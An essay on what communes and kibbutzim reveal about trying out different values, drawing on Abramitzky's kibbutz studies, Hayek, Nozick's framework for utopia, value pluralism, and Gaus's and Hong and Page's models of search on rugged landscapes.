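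A commune that lasts for decades has more time to add rules and leaves more documents in which historians can find them, so long survival might partly explain the number of rules rather than result from it. But the same should be true of secular communes, which showed no such pattern. A more likely explanation is that a believer who thinks God commands a uniform will not ask what it is for, while a socialist might.

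Even if strict rules do hold religious communes together, it doesn't follow that their values are better. Some religious communes may have lasted longer because their central promise was harder to test. Members who expect a reward in the next life cannot discover in this one that the promise was false, whereas members of a secular commune who expect brotherhood and plenty can find out within the first year. If so, the longest trials were not the most informative ones.

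How long a community lasts also depends on its size. *Optimising human community sizes* (2018) examined three historical samples of small farming communities and found that those of 50, 150 and 500 people were unusually common and lasted longer. A religious ideology seemed to help the larger ones stay together. Reaching a certain size doesn't improve a community's values, so longevity alone is weak evidence that those values are good.

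Rubin, Willis and Ludwig (2019), in *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities*, reject duration as a measure of success. In an influential 1972 study, the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter had called a commune successful if it lasted 25 years, which ignores what its members were trying to do. Members of Dancing Rabbit, an ecovillage, use about a tenth as much electricity and water as the average American and produce about a tenth as much rubbish, so they have achieved one of their aims however long the village lasts.

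Rubin and colleagues therefore surveyed communities that still exist. They wrote to more than 1,400 of them and got 215 usable responses, usually from one representative per community. They measured success with 13 questions, all about decision-making, including whether the process was fair to all and whether it excluded some voices. It is therefore not very surprising that the structure of decision-making predicted success better than anything else did. The person who answered for a community may also run its meetings, and communities that had collapsed could not reply.

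Judging communities by their own aims is fairer than judging them by how long they last, but it can't rank communities whose aims differ. Rubin and colleagues quote a critic who says that ecovillages do little about racial and social inequality because they weren't designed to. Members of an ecovillage may be satisfied with their progress, but someone who cares mainly about inequality will still think they chose the wrong project.

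### Prayer and cooperation

In a traditional kibbutz, the community paid for everyone's electricity, food and use of the shared cars, so a member who left the heating on all day paid only a tiny part of the bill. In *Does It Pay To Pray?*, Ruffle and Sosis (2003) recreated the temptation to overuse shared resources in a game. Two members of the same kibbutz, anonymous to each other, drew on a common pool, and each could take more at the other's expense. Some players came from secular kibbutzim and others from religious ones, which were otherwise much alike.

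Religious men cooperated more than religious women, secular men or secular women. The difference came from the men who attended synagogue daily, a duty that falls mainly on men in Orthodox Judaism. Religious men who went less often cooperated no more than religious women.

This is better evidence than the comparison between communes. Men and women in the same kibbutz share its income, teachings and neighbours, so none of these can explain why the men who prayed daily were more cooperative. But the experiment doesn't establish that prayer made them more cooperative, because men who already cared a lot about the community may have gone to synagogue more often. Self-selection could also explain why every group of kibbutz members cooperated more than city residents who had played the same game, since cooperative people may be more likely to join a kibbutz or to stay in one.

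The players were dealing with members of their own kibbutz, so the game measured how well people treat their own group. The families would certainly like cooperative neighbours, but an association of slaveholders might also have done well at the game.

### Who left the kibbutz

Abramitzky (2011) writes in *Lessons from the Kibbutz on the Equality-Incentives Trade-Off* that the founders of the kibbutzim wanted to create a "new human being" who cared more about the group than about himself. Members shared all income equally, owned no private property, ate together and raised their children in separate children's houses. A century after the first kibbutz, there were 268 of them with about 120,000 members, even though an economist would expect this arrangement to fail because able people would leave to earn more elsewhere, less able people would join so that others supported them, and everyone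 would be tempted to shirk.

Abramitzky (2007), in *The Limits of Equality*, explains the survival of kibbutzim by treating them as a kind of insurance. Suppose Hannah joins one at twenty, before she knows what she is good at. Half the members will eventually be able to earn 10 a year and the other half 4, so an equal share is 7. This is a reasonable deal at twenty, but if she learns at thirty that she could earn 10 in the city, she would gain 3 by leaving.

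Suppose the kibbutz also owns orchards and a factory that bring in another 4 per member. Hannah's share is then 11, and she can't take the orchards or factory with her, so she stays. If the kibbutz falls into debt and that income falls to 1 per member, her share drops to 8 and she leaves. Her departure lowers everyone else's share, which gives the next engineer a reason to leave too.

Many kibbutzim had borrowed heavily, largely to improve their housing, when inflation made loans easy to repay. The debts became a crisis in 1985, when an Israeli government programme to stop inflation left some kibbutzim owing enormous amounts and others unharmed. New regulations also stopped kibbutzim from borrowing from one another, so each had to rely on its own wealth. These changes created a natural experiment, a comparison that events set up without any researcher assigning people to groups.

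Abramitzky used census records to follow individual members from 1983 to 1995, and more than a fifth of them left in that time. Those who left were better educated and more skilled than those who stayed. Wealthier kibbutzim lost fewer members, but ideology had no important effect on how many people left. When many kibbutzim later moved away from equal sharing, the wealthier and the more socialist ones kept more of it, though wealth explained more of the differences than ideology did. The size of a kibbutz had no effect on how equal it remained.

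Because wealth kept members from leaving, a low exit rate doesn't establish that they liked their way of life. Leaving is also weaker evidence against equal sharing than it was against slavery, because an engineer who left a kibbutz got a pay rise. Her decision is good evidence that she would be richer elsewhere, but weak evidence that equal sharing is unfair or makes for a worse life, since she would have had the same reason to leave if equal sharing were perfectly just.

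### A crisis that changed members' minds

The debts also changed what members believed. Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Crisis and Disillusionment from Socialism*, examined national elections from 1977 to 2019 in 149 secular kibbutzim. Before the crisis, these kibbutzim gave more than 90% of their votes to left-wing parties. In the worst-hit kibbutzim, the crisis lowered that share by about 5 or 6 percentage points and roughly doubled the tiny vote for the right. In surveys, support for market wages was nearly half a standard deviation higher among their members than among members of unharmed kibbutzim.

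These changes lasted for more than twenty years. Members of the worst-hit kibbutzim also lost trust in their leaders. They regained it after the kibbutzim reached debt agreements with the banks and the government, but their belief in socialism did not recover. The effect on economic attitudes lasted longest among people who were 15 to 29 during the crisis and faded among those who were over 45.

This comparison works only if the kibbutzim that suffered most were no less socialist than the others before the crisis. The surveys began in 1989, when the crisis was already under way, so Abramitzky and colleagues looked for earlier signs of ideology. They checked how each kibbutz had voted, which political movement it belonged to, and how late it had begun letting children sleep at their parents' homes instead of in the children's house. With a few exceptions, none of these predicted how bad the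 crisis would be.

That makes the study more convincing, but also makes it harder to say that the members learned something about equality. If equally socialist kibbutzim fared very differently, a kibbutz's losses depended on its loans, not its values. If lightning burns down one village's barn, its people have no more reason to give up equal sharing than people in the next village do.

A disillusioned member could reply that the crisis exposed a real weakness in equal sharing, which protects each household against its own bad luck but not against bad luck that strikes the whole kibbutz. Members with no pension or property of their own suddenly realised how exposed they were. This is a fair concern for families thinking of pooling everything. But members of the unharmed kibbutzim could have learned the same thing by watching their neighbours, and they changed their minds much less.

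People in market economies usually respond to a crisis by wanting more redistribution, but kibbutz members responded by wanting less. Abramitzky and colleagues conclude that crises turn people against whatever system they live under. Both systems may deserve the blame, but people who blame the system for every disaster will sometimes abandon a good one.

### Attitudes before and after market wages

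From the late 1990s, many kibbutzim gave up equal sharing and let members keep what they earned. The quarter or so of members who had outside jobs kept their salaries, and the kibbutz paid the others roughly what their work would earn elsewhere. It then taxed these wages to support old people and members with very low earnings. The land and factories remained common property. Under the regulations, such a reform needed at least 75% of the votes at a general meeting, and members typically argued about it for two years before voting.

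*The Effect of Labor Market Liberalization on Political Behavior* (Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues, 2022) examines how these reforms affected members' values, using about 14,600 survey responses from 240 kibbutzim between 1993 and 2011. The kibbutzim reformed in different years, so the study could compare changes in attitudes at those that had just reformed with changes over the same period at those that had not yet reformed. A nationwide shift in favor of markets should have moved both groups together, so any additional change in the reformed kibbutzim was probably due to the reform. The table gives the estimated changes on a scale from 1 to 5.

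| What members were asked about | Change after the reform |
|---|---|
| Paying different wages for different work | +0.62 |
| Full privatisation | +0.41 |
| Extra pay for overtime | +0.26 |
| A mutual guarantee for weaker members | +0.17 |
| Collective ownership of personal assets, such as homes | −0.14 |
| "From each according to his ability, to each according to his needs" | −0.04 (no clear effect) |
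| How good the members' work ethic is | +0.49 |
| How good the kibbutz's economic condition is | +0.21 |

Support for overall equality also fell by about 4%. Members had become more favourable to both markets and a safety net, a combination Abramitzky and colleagues call "capitalism with compassion". According to the paper's abstract, support for joint ownership of the means of production fell, but the detailed results show no effect, and members still rated joint ownership at around 4 out of 5.

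The estimates get smaller if each kibbutz is allowed its own trend over time. The increase in support for different wages, for example, falls from 0.62 to 0.37. That is still a substantial change for communities that had treated equal pay as a founding principle.

People over 60 became at least as favourable to market pay as younger members did, and people without a degree about as favourable as graduates, even though older and less educated members probably gained less from the reform. Abramitzky and colleagues suggest that these members may have fallen behind their neighbours but still been better off than before. Older members may also have feared that their children would leave if the kibbutz didn't reform.

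Attitudes began to change during the two years of debate, before anyone had received a market wage. Members may have been responding to good arguments, or getting used to a result they expected. Their support for market wages rose further after the reform, so experience probably had some effect too. But the 2025 study, which uses a similar method, reports that it can't fully separate the effect of the debate from the effect of the reform. It also attributes only 11% to 16% of the crisis's effect on voting to the reforms that followed, so seeing the old system fail seems to have changed more votes than living under the new one.

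The economic improvement might not have impressed the founders, who wanted to make people less selfish. Traditional kibbutzim already had a standard of living that observers considered higher than the Israeli average. Higher incomes after the reform would be good evidence that wages encourage work, but would not show whether members had become better neighbours. Members did not think their relationships with one another had improved.

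### Learning or adjusting

Abramitzky and colleagues think members changed their views because they saw people working harder and living better. The ratings of work ethic fit this explanation, but they are not records of hours worked. Members who had voted for the reform or resigned themselves to it might also be inclined to think their neighbours had stopped shirking.

The members ended up supporting roughly the system they lived under, which combined market wages, a safety net and jointly owned factories. They would have given the same survey answers whether they had learned from experience that this mixture was best or had merely got used to it, as people with adaptive preferences do. The vote may also have made it easier to admit disliking equal pay by revealing how many neighbours already did, though this is less of a worry because the surveys were anonymous.

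These members come close to being the judges Mill wanted, because many of them had lived under both arrangements. But they had all lived with equal sharing first and wages second. Someone who receives a salary after thirty years of sharing everything may enjoy finally being able to decide what to buy, but someone who had spent those years worrying about the rent might be just as pleased to switch to equal sharing. To tell whether members preferred wages or only welcomed a change, we would also need kibbutzim that began with wages and switched to equal sharing.

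People living under communism in East Germany had much less choice about their system than members of communes and kibbutzim did. In a 2007 paper that Abramitzky and colleagues discuss, the economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found that, after reunification, East Germans supported government intervention more than West Germans did, although they expected the two groups to converge eventually. Seven years after the Berlin Wall fell, this support was markedly stronger among older East Germans than among younger ones.

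Many kibbutz members turned against equal sharing after living with it, but East Germans did not turn against state control in the same way, so living under a system does not simply teach people its faults. East Germans may have adjusted to communism and kept the attitudes it gave them, but they may also have learned the value of a guaranteed job, which most West Germans had never had. West Germans had spent the same decades adjusting to markets, so it would be unfair to treat their attitudes as neutral and ask only what had distorted those of East Germans.

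The differences between the two cases may have more to do with how the change affected people's lives than with what they learned from it. Abramitzky and colleagues point out that reformed kibbutzim kept caring for their elderly members, and that most members already knew the outside world from military service or jobs elsewhere. East Germans had to get used to a new economy and a new political system at once. An elderly East German who disliked the market may have been reacting to the upheaval as much as to the market.

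### A small community inside a large one

Most of these results come from people who chose communal life. The kibbutz founders were mainly young, unattached socialists with similar prospects who had trained together. Later, the more educated members were the most likely to leave. Rubin and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which residents of current intentional communities were among the happiest people in the world, but members who had been miserable had probably already left.

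Abramitzky and colleagues tried to rule out people moving in and out as an explanation for their findings. In the crisis study, they looked only at people who had been in the kibbutz at the time, and then only at those without a degree, who were less likely to leave. The results were similar. This makes it more credible that the crisis changed people's minds, but we can't infer from it how 200 ordinary families, most of whom have never wanted to live in a commune, would respond to sharing their income.

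The number of independent cases is also smaller than it looks. The game about prayer could draw on only 16 religious kibbutzim. Thousands of people answered the kibbutz surveys, but they had all been through the same national crisis, and most of their communities belonged to one of two political movements. A different crisis, such as a collapse in city wages, might have left them with more faith in equal sharing.

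Finally, the kibbutzim, whose members make up about 2% of Israel's Jewish population, faced both help and competition from the country around them. The government and the banks forgave much of their debt, and 214 kibbutzim eventually joined the main debt agreement. Without this relief, some might have gone bankrupt, and historians would now count them as failures of equal sharing. Falling farm prices reduced their income, and a high-tech boom in the 1990s offered their most skilled members better jobs elsewhere.

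In the earlier example, Hannah stayed because her share of 11 was more than the 10 she could earn in the city. If city salaries rise to 12, she will leave, although nothing in the kibbutz has changed. If the 200 families settle a week's sail from the nearest town, they will find it easier to keep their engineers than a kibbutz an hour from Tel Aviv would, but the distance won't make equal sharing any fairer.

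## Leaving the choice of values to many communities

Suppose 50 groups of about 200 families each are settling the same coast. The governor who grants them land could make every settlement adopt the mixed arrangement or let each group decide for itself. The governor knows from reading about the kibbutzim that equal sharing suited some people and drove others away. That is a reason not to impose equal sharing on everyone, but it doesn't follow that the governor should impose nothing.

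### Hayek's argument from ignorance

In *The Constitution of Liberty*, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that nobody in the governor's position could know enough to choose for everyone. The Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) published part of the book as *The Case for Freedom* (1960). If we knew our future wishes as well as everything that affects our present ones, he wrote, "there would be little case for liberty".

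Hayek argued that a society runs on far more knowledge than any one person has, so even the wisest person knows only slightly more of it than the most ignorant. Much of this knowledge consists of habits and skills that people can't put into words, so they couldn't report it to the governor if asked. And no one can predict who will make the next useful discovery. A freedom that one person in a million uses may therefore do more good than one that everybody uses, and a governor who permits only what looks beneficial will prevent discoveries that nobody foresaw.

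Hayek applied this to aims as well as methods. New aims start with a few people and sometimes spread to most. We often can't say why we think something is good, or who is right when we disagree. He objected only to a single body with the power to stop others from trying something different, not to communes or other tightly organised groups.

Hayek also thought that moral rules improve gradually only if people follow them voluntarily. A law changes for everyone at once, whereas a settler who thinks a custom is mistaken can break it and accept the neighbours' disapproval. If groups living side by side follow partly different rules, people can adopt the ones that work better. But in *The Constitution of Liberty* he denied that anyone could construct a whole new morality, because each generation has to take most of its values for granted while it revises a few. He would have let the families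 found a commune on a theory of justice, but he probably wouldn't have expected it to work well.

The economics website Econlib (2017) objects that the case for freedom would be strong even if we all knew our future wants. This seems right, since a governor who knew exactly what Hannah wanted might still refuse to let her have it.

Another difficulty is that the 50 groups are ignorant too. Their advantage over the governor is that each mistake affects only 200 families, and the other groups can learn from it. But the governor could get the same advantage by drawing lots and ordering ten settlements to share everything and another ten to share nothing. The results would be easier to interpret, because nobody would have volunteered.

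Hayek's best reply is that a central authority would test only the ideas that already seemed promising. He imagined a civilisation that allowed only the experiments favoured by prevailing opinion, and thought it might come to a standstill. That is a good reason to let groups propose their own trials, but it doesn't explain why the governor shouldn't also assign people to communes by lot. That requires a moral claim, such as that the governor has no right to choose people's lives for them.

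### Nozick's framework for utopia

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick defended a minimal state, limited to protecting people's lives, liberty and property and enforcing their contracts. In the book's last chapter, "A Framework for Utopia", he argued that people could build many different utopias inside such a state.

According to Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), Nozick saw no reason to think that one community would be ideal for everyone. He doubted it mainly because people are so different. His examples, quoted in Pelligra's *Robert Nozick and the utopia of utopias*, include Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso, Buddha, Frank Sinatra and "you and your parents". Some goods also exclude others, so even people who care about the same things may want them in different proportions. And he thought human life was too complicated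 for anyone to design a good society from scratch. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he imagines cavemen meeting to plan the best possible society for all time, and asks whether the reasons we smile at them also apply to us.

Nozick's model of utopia begins with a thought experiment, which Thousand Nations' *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) quotes. You can create any world you like by imagining it and its inhabitants, but they can all do the same. If you imagine a world in which 500 admirers cook your meals, they will imagine worlds they prefer and leave. You can't prevent this by imagining admirers who love cooking for you, because the model doesn't let you specify what the inhabitants want, as Bader explains in *The framework for utopia*. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another stable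 world where they would rather live. Stable worlds are utopias for the people in them, and since people want different things, there are many such worlds.

In real life, people can't create a new world by imagining it, but they can move to another community or found one. Nozick connected his model with what economists call the core of an economy, the set of outcomes that no group could improve on for its own members by breaking away. Suppose a commune consists of two engineers, who can each produce 10 a year, and four labourers, who can each produce 4. An equal share is 6, so each engineer would gain 4 by leaving. But if living with the whole group is worth another 5 a year to each engineer, staying is worth 11, so they will stay. Whether equal sharing is stable therefore depends on what the commune's members value as well as on what they can earn.

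A community inside the framework can be much stricter than the state around it, and may ban private property or alcohol as long as its members joined voluntarily. Nozick thought socialists had no reason to object to the framework, because they could share with one another inside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1978 essay in which he treated the kibbutzim as a test of how many people would choose socialism, and estimated the share at about 6% of Israeli adults. He suspected that socialists are tempted to use force because they expect so few volunteers.

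A village of volunteers won't satisfy the many socialists who think that the rich owe support to the poor, because the rich needn't join it.

### Designing one society or filtering many

Nozick distinguished two ways of arriving at a good society. With a design device, a planner works out one society in advance and builds it. A filter device produces many candidates and eliminates the failures. In his framework, people produce candidates by founding communities, and filter them by abandoning some, splitting others, and altering the ones they want to keep. For example, if young adults keep leaving a commune because they dislike the dining hall, it can give every household a kitchen, and other communes may copy the idea. The filter also improves, because people who have seen a commune with private kitchens will expect more of the next one they visit.

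Bader warns against treating this as Nozick's main argument. Nozick offered it to readers who think one kind of community is best for everyone, which he believed was false. Even they don't know what that community would be like, so they have reason to let people try several. The two arguments have different implications for the long run. If people need different communities because they are different, the coast should always have a variety of villages. If variety is useful only because we are ignorant, it can shrink as people learn, and in a century everyone might reasonably live the same way.

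A filter can select only from candidates that people produce. Bader points out that the framework allows experiments but doesn't require any, so people may be too reluctant to try new things. If all 50 groups cautiously chose the mixed arrangement, a government that paid a few of them to try something else would learn more than a minimal state would.

### What the framework takes for granted

On Nozick's account, a community is a utopia if its members wouldn't rather live anywhere else. We can conclude this from the fact that nobody leaves only if several conditions hold, which Bader makes explicit:

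1. People's own standards decide which institutions are best for them.
2. They could move to another community at no cost.
3. Nobody forces them to stay.
4. They aren't mistaken about which other communities would last.
5. If several of them would be better off moving together, they can arrange it.
6. They have the willpower to leave a community they think is worse.

People on the coast would often fail to meet these conditions. A family might stay in a commune because it can't afford to move. Five friends might all want to leave but each wait for the others. Somebody else might stay because they wrongly believe the village they would prefer is about to collapse. Bader concludes that preventing such failures might take a state that does more than Nozick's, for instance by making it cheaper to move.

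This argument also doesn't depend on how people came to be satisfied. Bader points out that a community could brainwash everyone who was unhappy, or even kill them, and everyone left would be living where they most wanted to. Nozick's theory of individual rights forbids this, but he hoped the framework would support the minimal state without that theory.

The argument can count against letting people leave. Suppose a commune would collapse without its only doctor, who wants to go. If the aim is to get as many people as possible into their favourite community, we should force the doctor to stay, since only the doctor would then be in the wrong one. Bader uses a similar case to show that a minimal state may not be the best way to approach utopia. Anyone who thinks the doctor should be free to go, whatever happens to the commune, is relying on a right to leave.

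In other cases, the framework gives people more freedom than Nozick's theory of rights does. If Hannah signs a contract to stay for five years and hates the commune after one, his theory allows the commune to hold her to the contract. The framework argument implies that she should leave, because she would rather live elsewhere.

### Muldoon on the freedom to reject an arrangement

Ryan Muldoon's *Expanding the justificatory framework of Mill's experiments in living* (2015) proposes that our ability to reject consensus views and try alternatives justifies our political culture. Some philosophers think instead that a political order is justified if everyone can accept it for reasons they share. Muldoon starts from Mill's complaint that heavy pressure to fit in makes people mediocre, and connects it to this demand for shared reasons.

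Schliesser explains that Muldoon extends Mill's experiments in living from individuals to whole societies. People can try out different ideas of a good life and different rules for living with those who disagree with them. The process never ends, and people can learn from it why some of their existing customs work so well.

Muldoon reads Mill as claiming that we have better grounds for our conceptions of the good when fewer people share the same one. The claim has some merit. If everybody on the coast grew up with equal sharing, their agreement that it is fair is weak evidence, because none of them has seen anything else. Their confidence would be better founded if some villages had given up equal sharing for private earnings and later returned to it.

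New Lanark, the mill village that Robert Owen ran, resembled Muldoon's experiments in that it involved a whole community and lasted for years. But Schliesser notes that it was anti-individualist. Owen chose the principles, taught them to the villagers from an early age, and proposed to apply them to the whole nation from the top down. The villagers' acceptance does little to justify Owen's principles by Muldoon's standard, because they had not been free to develop an alternative.

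Letting communities experiment is a good way to justify a common fund or a tax on harvests, where decent people disagree and can change their minds, but not the ban on slavery, which shouldn't depend on whether anyone has been free to try slavery and reject it. It also has trouble justifying the freedom to experiment, because a society that abolished that freedom as a test might be unable to bring it back.

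### Objections from those who lose

Nozick admitted that his framework would not please everyone. He distinguished existentialists, who are content to live their own way, from missionaries, who want to persuade everybody else, and imperialists, who are willing to use force. Bader argues that imperialists can have their own village, because the framework prevents them only from conquering others. But he accepts the philosopher Mark Fowler's point that communities may feel the minimal state is forcing its ideals on them. Any framework will impose its ideals on people who would prefer a different one.

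The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests replying, without appealing to rights, that anyone who understands how hard it is to identify the best society has reason to give up force. This argument may persuade an imperialist who has doubts, but not one who is certain that God commands the whole coast to be holy. Defenders of the framework should admit that it favours choice over holiness. They can still argue that it is fairer than conquest, because it lets the believers keep their village, while conquest would leave their neighbours nothing.

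Children don't choose the community they grow up in. Nozick thought they must somehow learn about the alternatives, but saw that their parents might not want them to know about a sexually free community a hundred miles away. The US Supreme Court faced the same conflict in 1972, when it let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. One judge objected that only one of the three children in the case had testified about what she wanted. No society lets small children choose how they are raised, so the most a framework can do is protect their ability to choose later.

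People who need care have a different problem. Wolff, in *Robert Nozick, Libertarianism, And Utopia*, writes that for many of the old, the sick and the poor, the minimal state is less a dream than a nightmare. The commune with two engineers shows why. If it takes in one person too ill to work, the equal share falls from 6 to about 5.1, and staying is still worth slightly more than 10 to the engineers. If it takes in a second, the share falls to 4.5, staying is worth only 9.5, and the engineers leave. Communities that care for the sick will attract people who need help and lose those who pay for it, even if most people on the coast think the sick deserve care. A tax on every community would prevent this, but a minimal state can't levy one for that purpose.

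People who leave may also lose everything they have worked for. In 1970 Canada's Supreme Court ruled that men expelled from a Hutterite colony for joining another church had no claim to any of the colony's property, all of which was held in common. Nozick could reply that members accept this risk when they join, which is fair for adults who had other options but not for people born in the colony.

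A community can also harm people who never joined it, for example by damming a river that runs through the next village. Nozick wanted the state to stop communities from seizing each other's assets, but Bader points out that the framework argument doesn't specify who owns what, so it can't settle whether the upstream village is taking its neighbours' water or using its own. People with different values will also disagree about what counts as harm. Vegetarians may disagree with the owners of the slaughterhouse across the river about whether it harms anyone.

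Finally, rich communities could buy the harbour and the best land, leaving everyone else to try out their values on a swamp. If a village there tries equal sharing and fails, the cause may be the land rather than the sharing. Nozick's theory limits acquisition by giving people a just complaint if what others acquire leaves them worse off overall, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the baseline is low, roughly how well off they would be if nobody owned any natural resources. A village on a swamp could easily be better off than that and still have no chance of competing. The framework could reserve some good land for new communities, though the villages that wanted to buy it would object.

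### Rules for fair trials

These objections suggest that the governor should enforce more than peace and contracts. They don't show that the governor should choose values for everyone, because children and the sick can also do badly under a single system, and then they have no other to move to. The table lists rules that would address the main complaints, and the drawbacks of each.

| | What the governor would enforce | What it would cost |
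|---|---|---|
| Exit | Anyone may leave with a modest share of the property they helped build, and some community must take them in | A commune may have to sell boats or land when many members leave |
| Education | Every child learns to read, acquires skills that are useful elsewhere, and meets people who live differently | Strict religious communities may lose more of their young |
| Harm | No community may enslave or attack anyone, or pass its costs on to outsiders, and all of them help pay for people who can't support themselves | Communities lose some income and control, and outside judges decide what counts as harm |
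| Information | Communities publish their debts, deaths and departures, and recruits can talk to former members | Members lose some privacy, and a struggling community may find it harder to recruit |

Some of these rules conflict with what makes a community worth trying. A common fund, for example, may not survive if high earners can take their money out at any time. The governor could let the commune pay leavers over ten years, which would help the fund survive but make leaving harder. No number of years is neutral, because people who value fellowship will want a longer period than people who value independence.

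Enforcing the rules also requires judges, school inspectors and taxes, so the state is not minimal. Nozick would have objected to the taxes. But anyone who wants people to learn from the trials has a good reason to accept the taxes, because a village that survives by hiding its debts or keeping its children ignorant provides misleading evidence about its values.

### From plural values to a plural society

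Many people would defend the 50 settlements more simply, by saying that there are many real values, so there should be many ways of life. William Galston, one of several political theorists who have developed this idea, argues for leaving people alone because goods have no common measure. He would tolerate a wide range of groups, including some that don't encourage their members to think for themselves, as long as people can leave.

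George Crowder argues that if many goods are valuable, we have reason to promote a diversity of them. He also argues that people need to think critically about their choices when goods conflict and no general rule can rank them, so he wants the state to promote personal autonomy. He would interfere more than Galston with a community that taught its children only to obey.

John Gray thinks pluralism undermines the special status liberals give to freedom. If there are many values and none always comes first, then choice and autonomy don't either, and a society that puts order or tradition ahead of them may be legitimate. Gray wants communities with different values to look for terms on which they can live together in peace.

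The three pluralists reach very different conclusions, which suggests that each relies on something besides pluralism. Galston assumes that people need a special justification for coercing others, Crowder that more kinds of good are better than fewer, and Gray that peace is worth having even on terms nobody thinks ideal. These assumptions may all be reasonable, but they are further value judgements, and a pluralist could rank solidarity above any of them. Even if equality and independence are both real values, it doesn't follow that one village should specialise in equality and another in independence. The governor could accept pluralism and still require every village to adopt the mixed arrangement, because it contains some of both.

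Adding a premise about ignorance and learning repairs the argument:

1. Communities can combine security, freedom, fellowship and other goods in many ways.
2. Nobody knows beforehand which combinations will be good for which people.
3. Living under different combinations reveals things that people couldn't have learned by thinking, and others can learn from the results.
4. What people learn is worth the cost to those who live under the worse arrangements.
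5. So the governor should let communities try different combinations, within rules that protect the people in them.

With these premises, pluralism hardly matters to the conclusion, because a hedonist who doesn't know what sort of village gives people the most pleasure has the same reason to want trials. Pluralism matters more to how the trials might end. A hedonist can hope that they will eventually identify the most pleasant village for each kind of person, whereas a pluralist who thinks that some good lives are incomparable will expect several kinds of village to remain, with no fact about which is best even for Hannah.

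The third premise is the hardest to defend in light of the kibbutzim, since their members may just have got used to market wages. The fourth is a moral claim, and people will disagree about it. For example, a family that puts security first will want strong evidence that people on the coast are learning something before it lets a neighbouring village go hungry.

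## How many trials are needed, and how independent they must be

How much people on the coast learn depends on how many of the 50 villages try something different, and on whether each village makes its own mistakes or repeats its neighbours'. Philosophers and economists have modelled both factors mathematically, usually by representing the choice of a way of life as a search for high ground by people who can see only a few steps ahead.

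### Stuck on a low hill

Suppose a village has to decide whether to keep a common fund and whether to open every household's accounts to the neighbours. The table shows a score for each of the four combinations, on a scale that everyone accepts for now.

| | No common fund | Common fund |
|---|---|---|
| Private accounts | 5 | 3 |
| Open accounts | 4 | 8 |

A fund with private accounts is easy to cheat, and open accounts without a fund only let people snoop. A fund with open accounts works well because members can see that nobody is cheating. If a village starts with neither practice, changes one at a time and keeps only improvements, it will try each practice, drop it, and stay at 5. If it starts with just one, it will reach 8 by adopting both, as long as it compares adding the other practice with dropping the one it has.

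Biologists call this a rugged landscape. Neighbouring points differ in one feature, height represents success, and 5 is a local optimum, which means that changing any one feature reduces success. A standard version, by the biologist Stuart Kauffman, has N features, and each feature's contribution to success depends on K others. If K is 0, the landscape has a single peak, and anyone who keeps going up will reach it. If K is as large as possible, changing one feature changes the contribution of all the others, so the heights of neighbouring points are unrelated.

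Ten practices, each on or off, make 1,024 arrangements, and each arrangement has ten neighbours. In that extreme case, the scores of an arrangement and its neighbours are 11 unrelated numbers. The arrangement is a peak if its score is the highest, which has a 1 in 11 chance, so there are about 93 peaks. A village that only moves to higher-scoring neighbours will probably stop on one of the lower peaks.

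A village could change several practices at once. But there are 45 ways to change two out of ten and 210 ways to change four, and nobody can predict much about a village that has changed four. A homeland could also send out many villages from different starting points. In the two-practice example, a village that picks its first arrangement at random has a one-in-four chance of starting at 5 and staying there. The chance that five such villages all do so is about one in a thousand. But if 50 villages all copy a homeland that has neither practice, all 50 will stay at 5.

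### Gaus on near improvements and distant ideals

Gerald Gaus, an American political philosopher, applied this model to justice in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), where he argued against philosophers who describe a perfectly just society and want reformers to steer towards it. In a later reply to critics, he imagines a society that can organise each of public goods, private goods, incomes and employment through the market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote, which makes 81 possible societies. At present a bureaucracy provides public goods and the market handles the other three. A market socialist gives this society 50 points out of 100 for justice. The socialist's ideal society, which scores 100, would keep the market for private goods and put the other three to a vote.

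Voting on public goods would bring the society closer to this ideal, but rich people might then dominate the votes, which would lower the score to 40. Letting bureaucrats set incomes would raise the score to 60, but would move the society further from the ideal by putting experts in charge instead of citizens. Gaus calls this dilemma "The Choice", and thinks it is almost certain to arise when many institutions affect one another. He doubts that the ideal is worth the sacrifice, because reformers can estimate how a slightly different society would work but not a very different one. If they ever got close to the ideal, they would probably have changed their minds about what it was.

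Another socialist might look at the same options and see no dilemma. For someone who thinks the main thing is to take incomes away from the market, handing them to bureaucrats is already a step towards the ideal. Gaus therefore thinks people who see the social world differently can help one another when they get stuck. *The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order* (Gaus 2018) gives the example of two teams improving a product. Both find that version 2 is better than version 1. The first team goes on to versions 3 and 4, finds them worse, and gives up. The second team thinks of version 5 as a small variation on version 2, tries it, and finds it much better. The first team can now use version 5 too, provided it agrees that version 5 is better.

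People often disagree about ethics. The more a village's outlook differs from ours, the more likely it is to notice what we have missed, but the less likely we are to understand or admire what it finds. Gaus calls this the Fundamental Diversity Dilemma, and illustrates it with a radical atheist and an evangelical Christian who each think the other is beyond reason. They will never learn from each other directly, but the evangelical may listen to a Catholic scientist, who talks to a broad-minded secular scientist, who is on good terms with the atheist.

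For this reason Gaus opposed sorting people into like-minded communities, which is roughly how Nozick's filter device would work. Members of such a community can live as they think right, but they lose contact with the people most able to correct them. Gaus preferred a society in which everyone belongs to several overlapping groups with different rules. For example, a professor can demand strict standards of evidence from students without demanding them from the pastor at church.

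This is a good way to test rules that a few people can adopt by themselves. Gaus mentions students in the 1960s, who changed sexual morality for themselves and eventually for many others, but could not change the rules of property without retreating to a commune. The 200 families disagree about property, so they would still need separate villages. They could keep some of the benefit of overlapping groups if people from different villages traded, married and visited one another.

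### The theorem about diverse problem-solvers

Gaus built on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page proved in 2004, often summed up as "diversity trumps ability". Their problem-solvers all search the same landscape and agree on the value of every point, but look for improvements in different ways. Hong and Page assume that no solver makes things worse, that no single solver always finds the best point, that some solver can improve on every point except the best, and that one solver is better on average than each of the others. Under these conditions, a large enough group picked at random from a big enough crowd does better than a group of the same size made up of the crowd's best individuals.

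This is because a group stops only where all its members are stuck. In the two-practice village, everyone who changes one practice at a time gets stuck at 5, but a settler who thinks of "a fund with open books" as one reform can reach 8 in one step. Adding this settler would help far more than adding a hundred more people who change one practice at a time.

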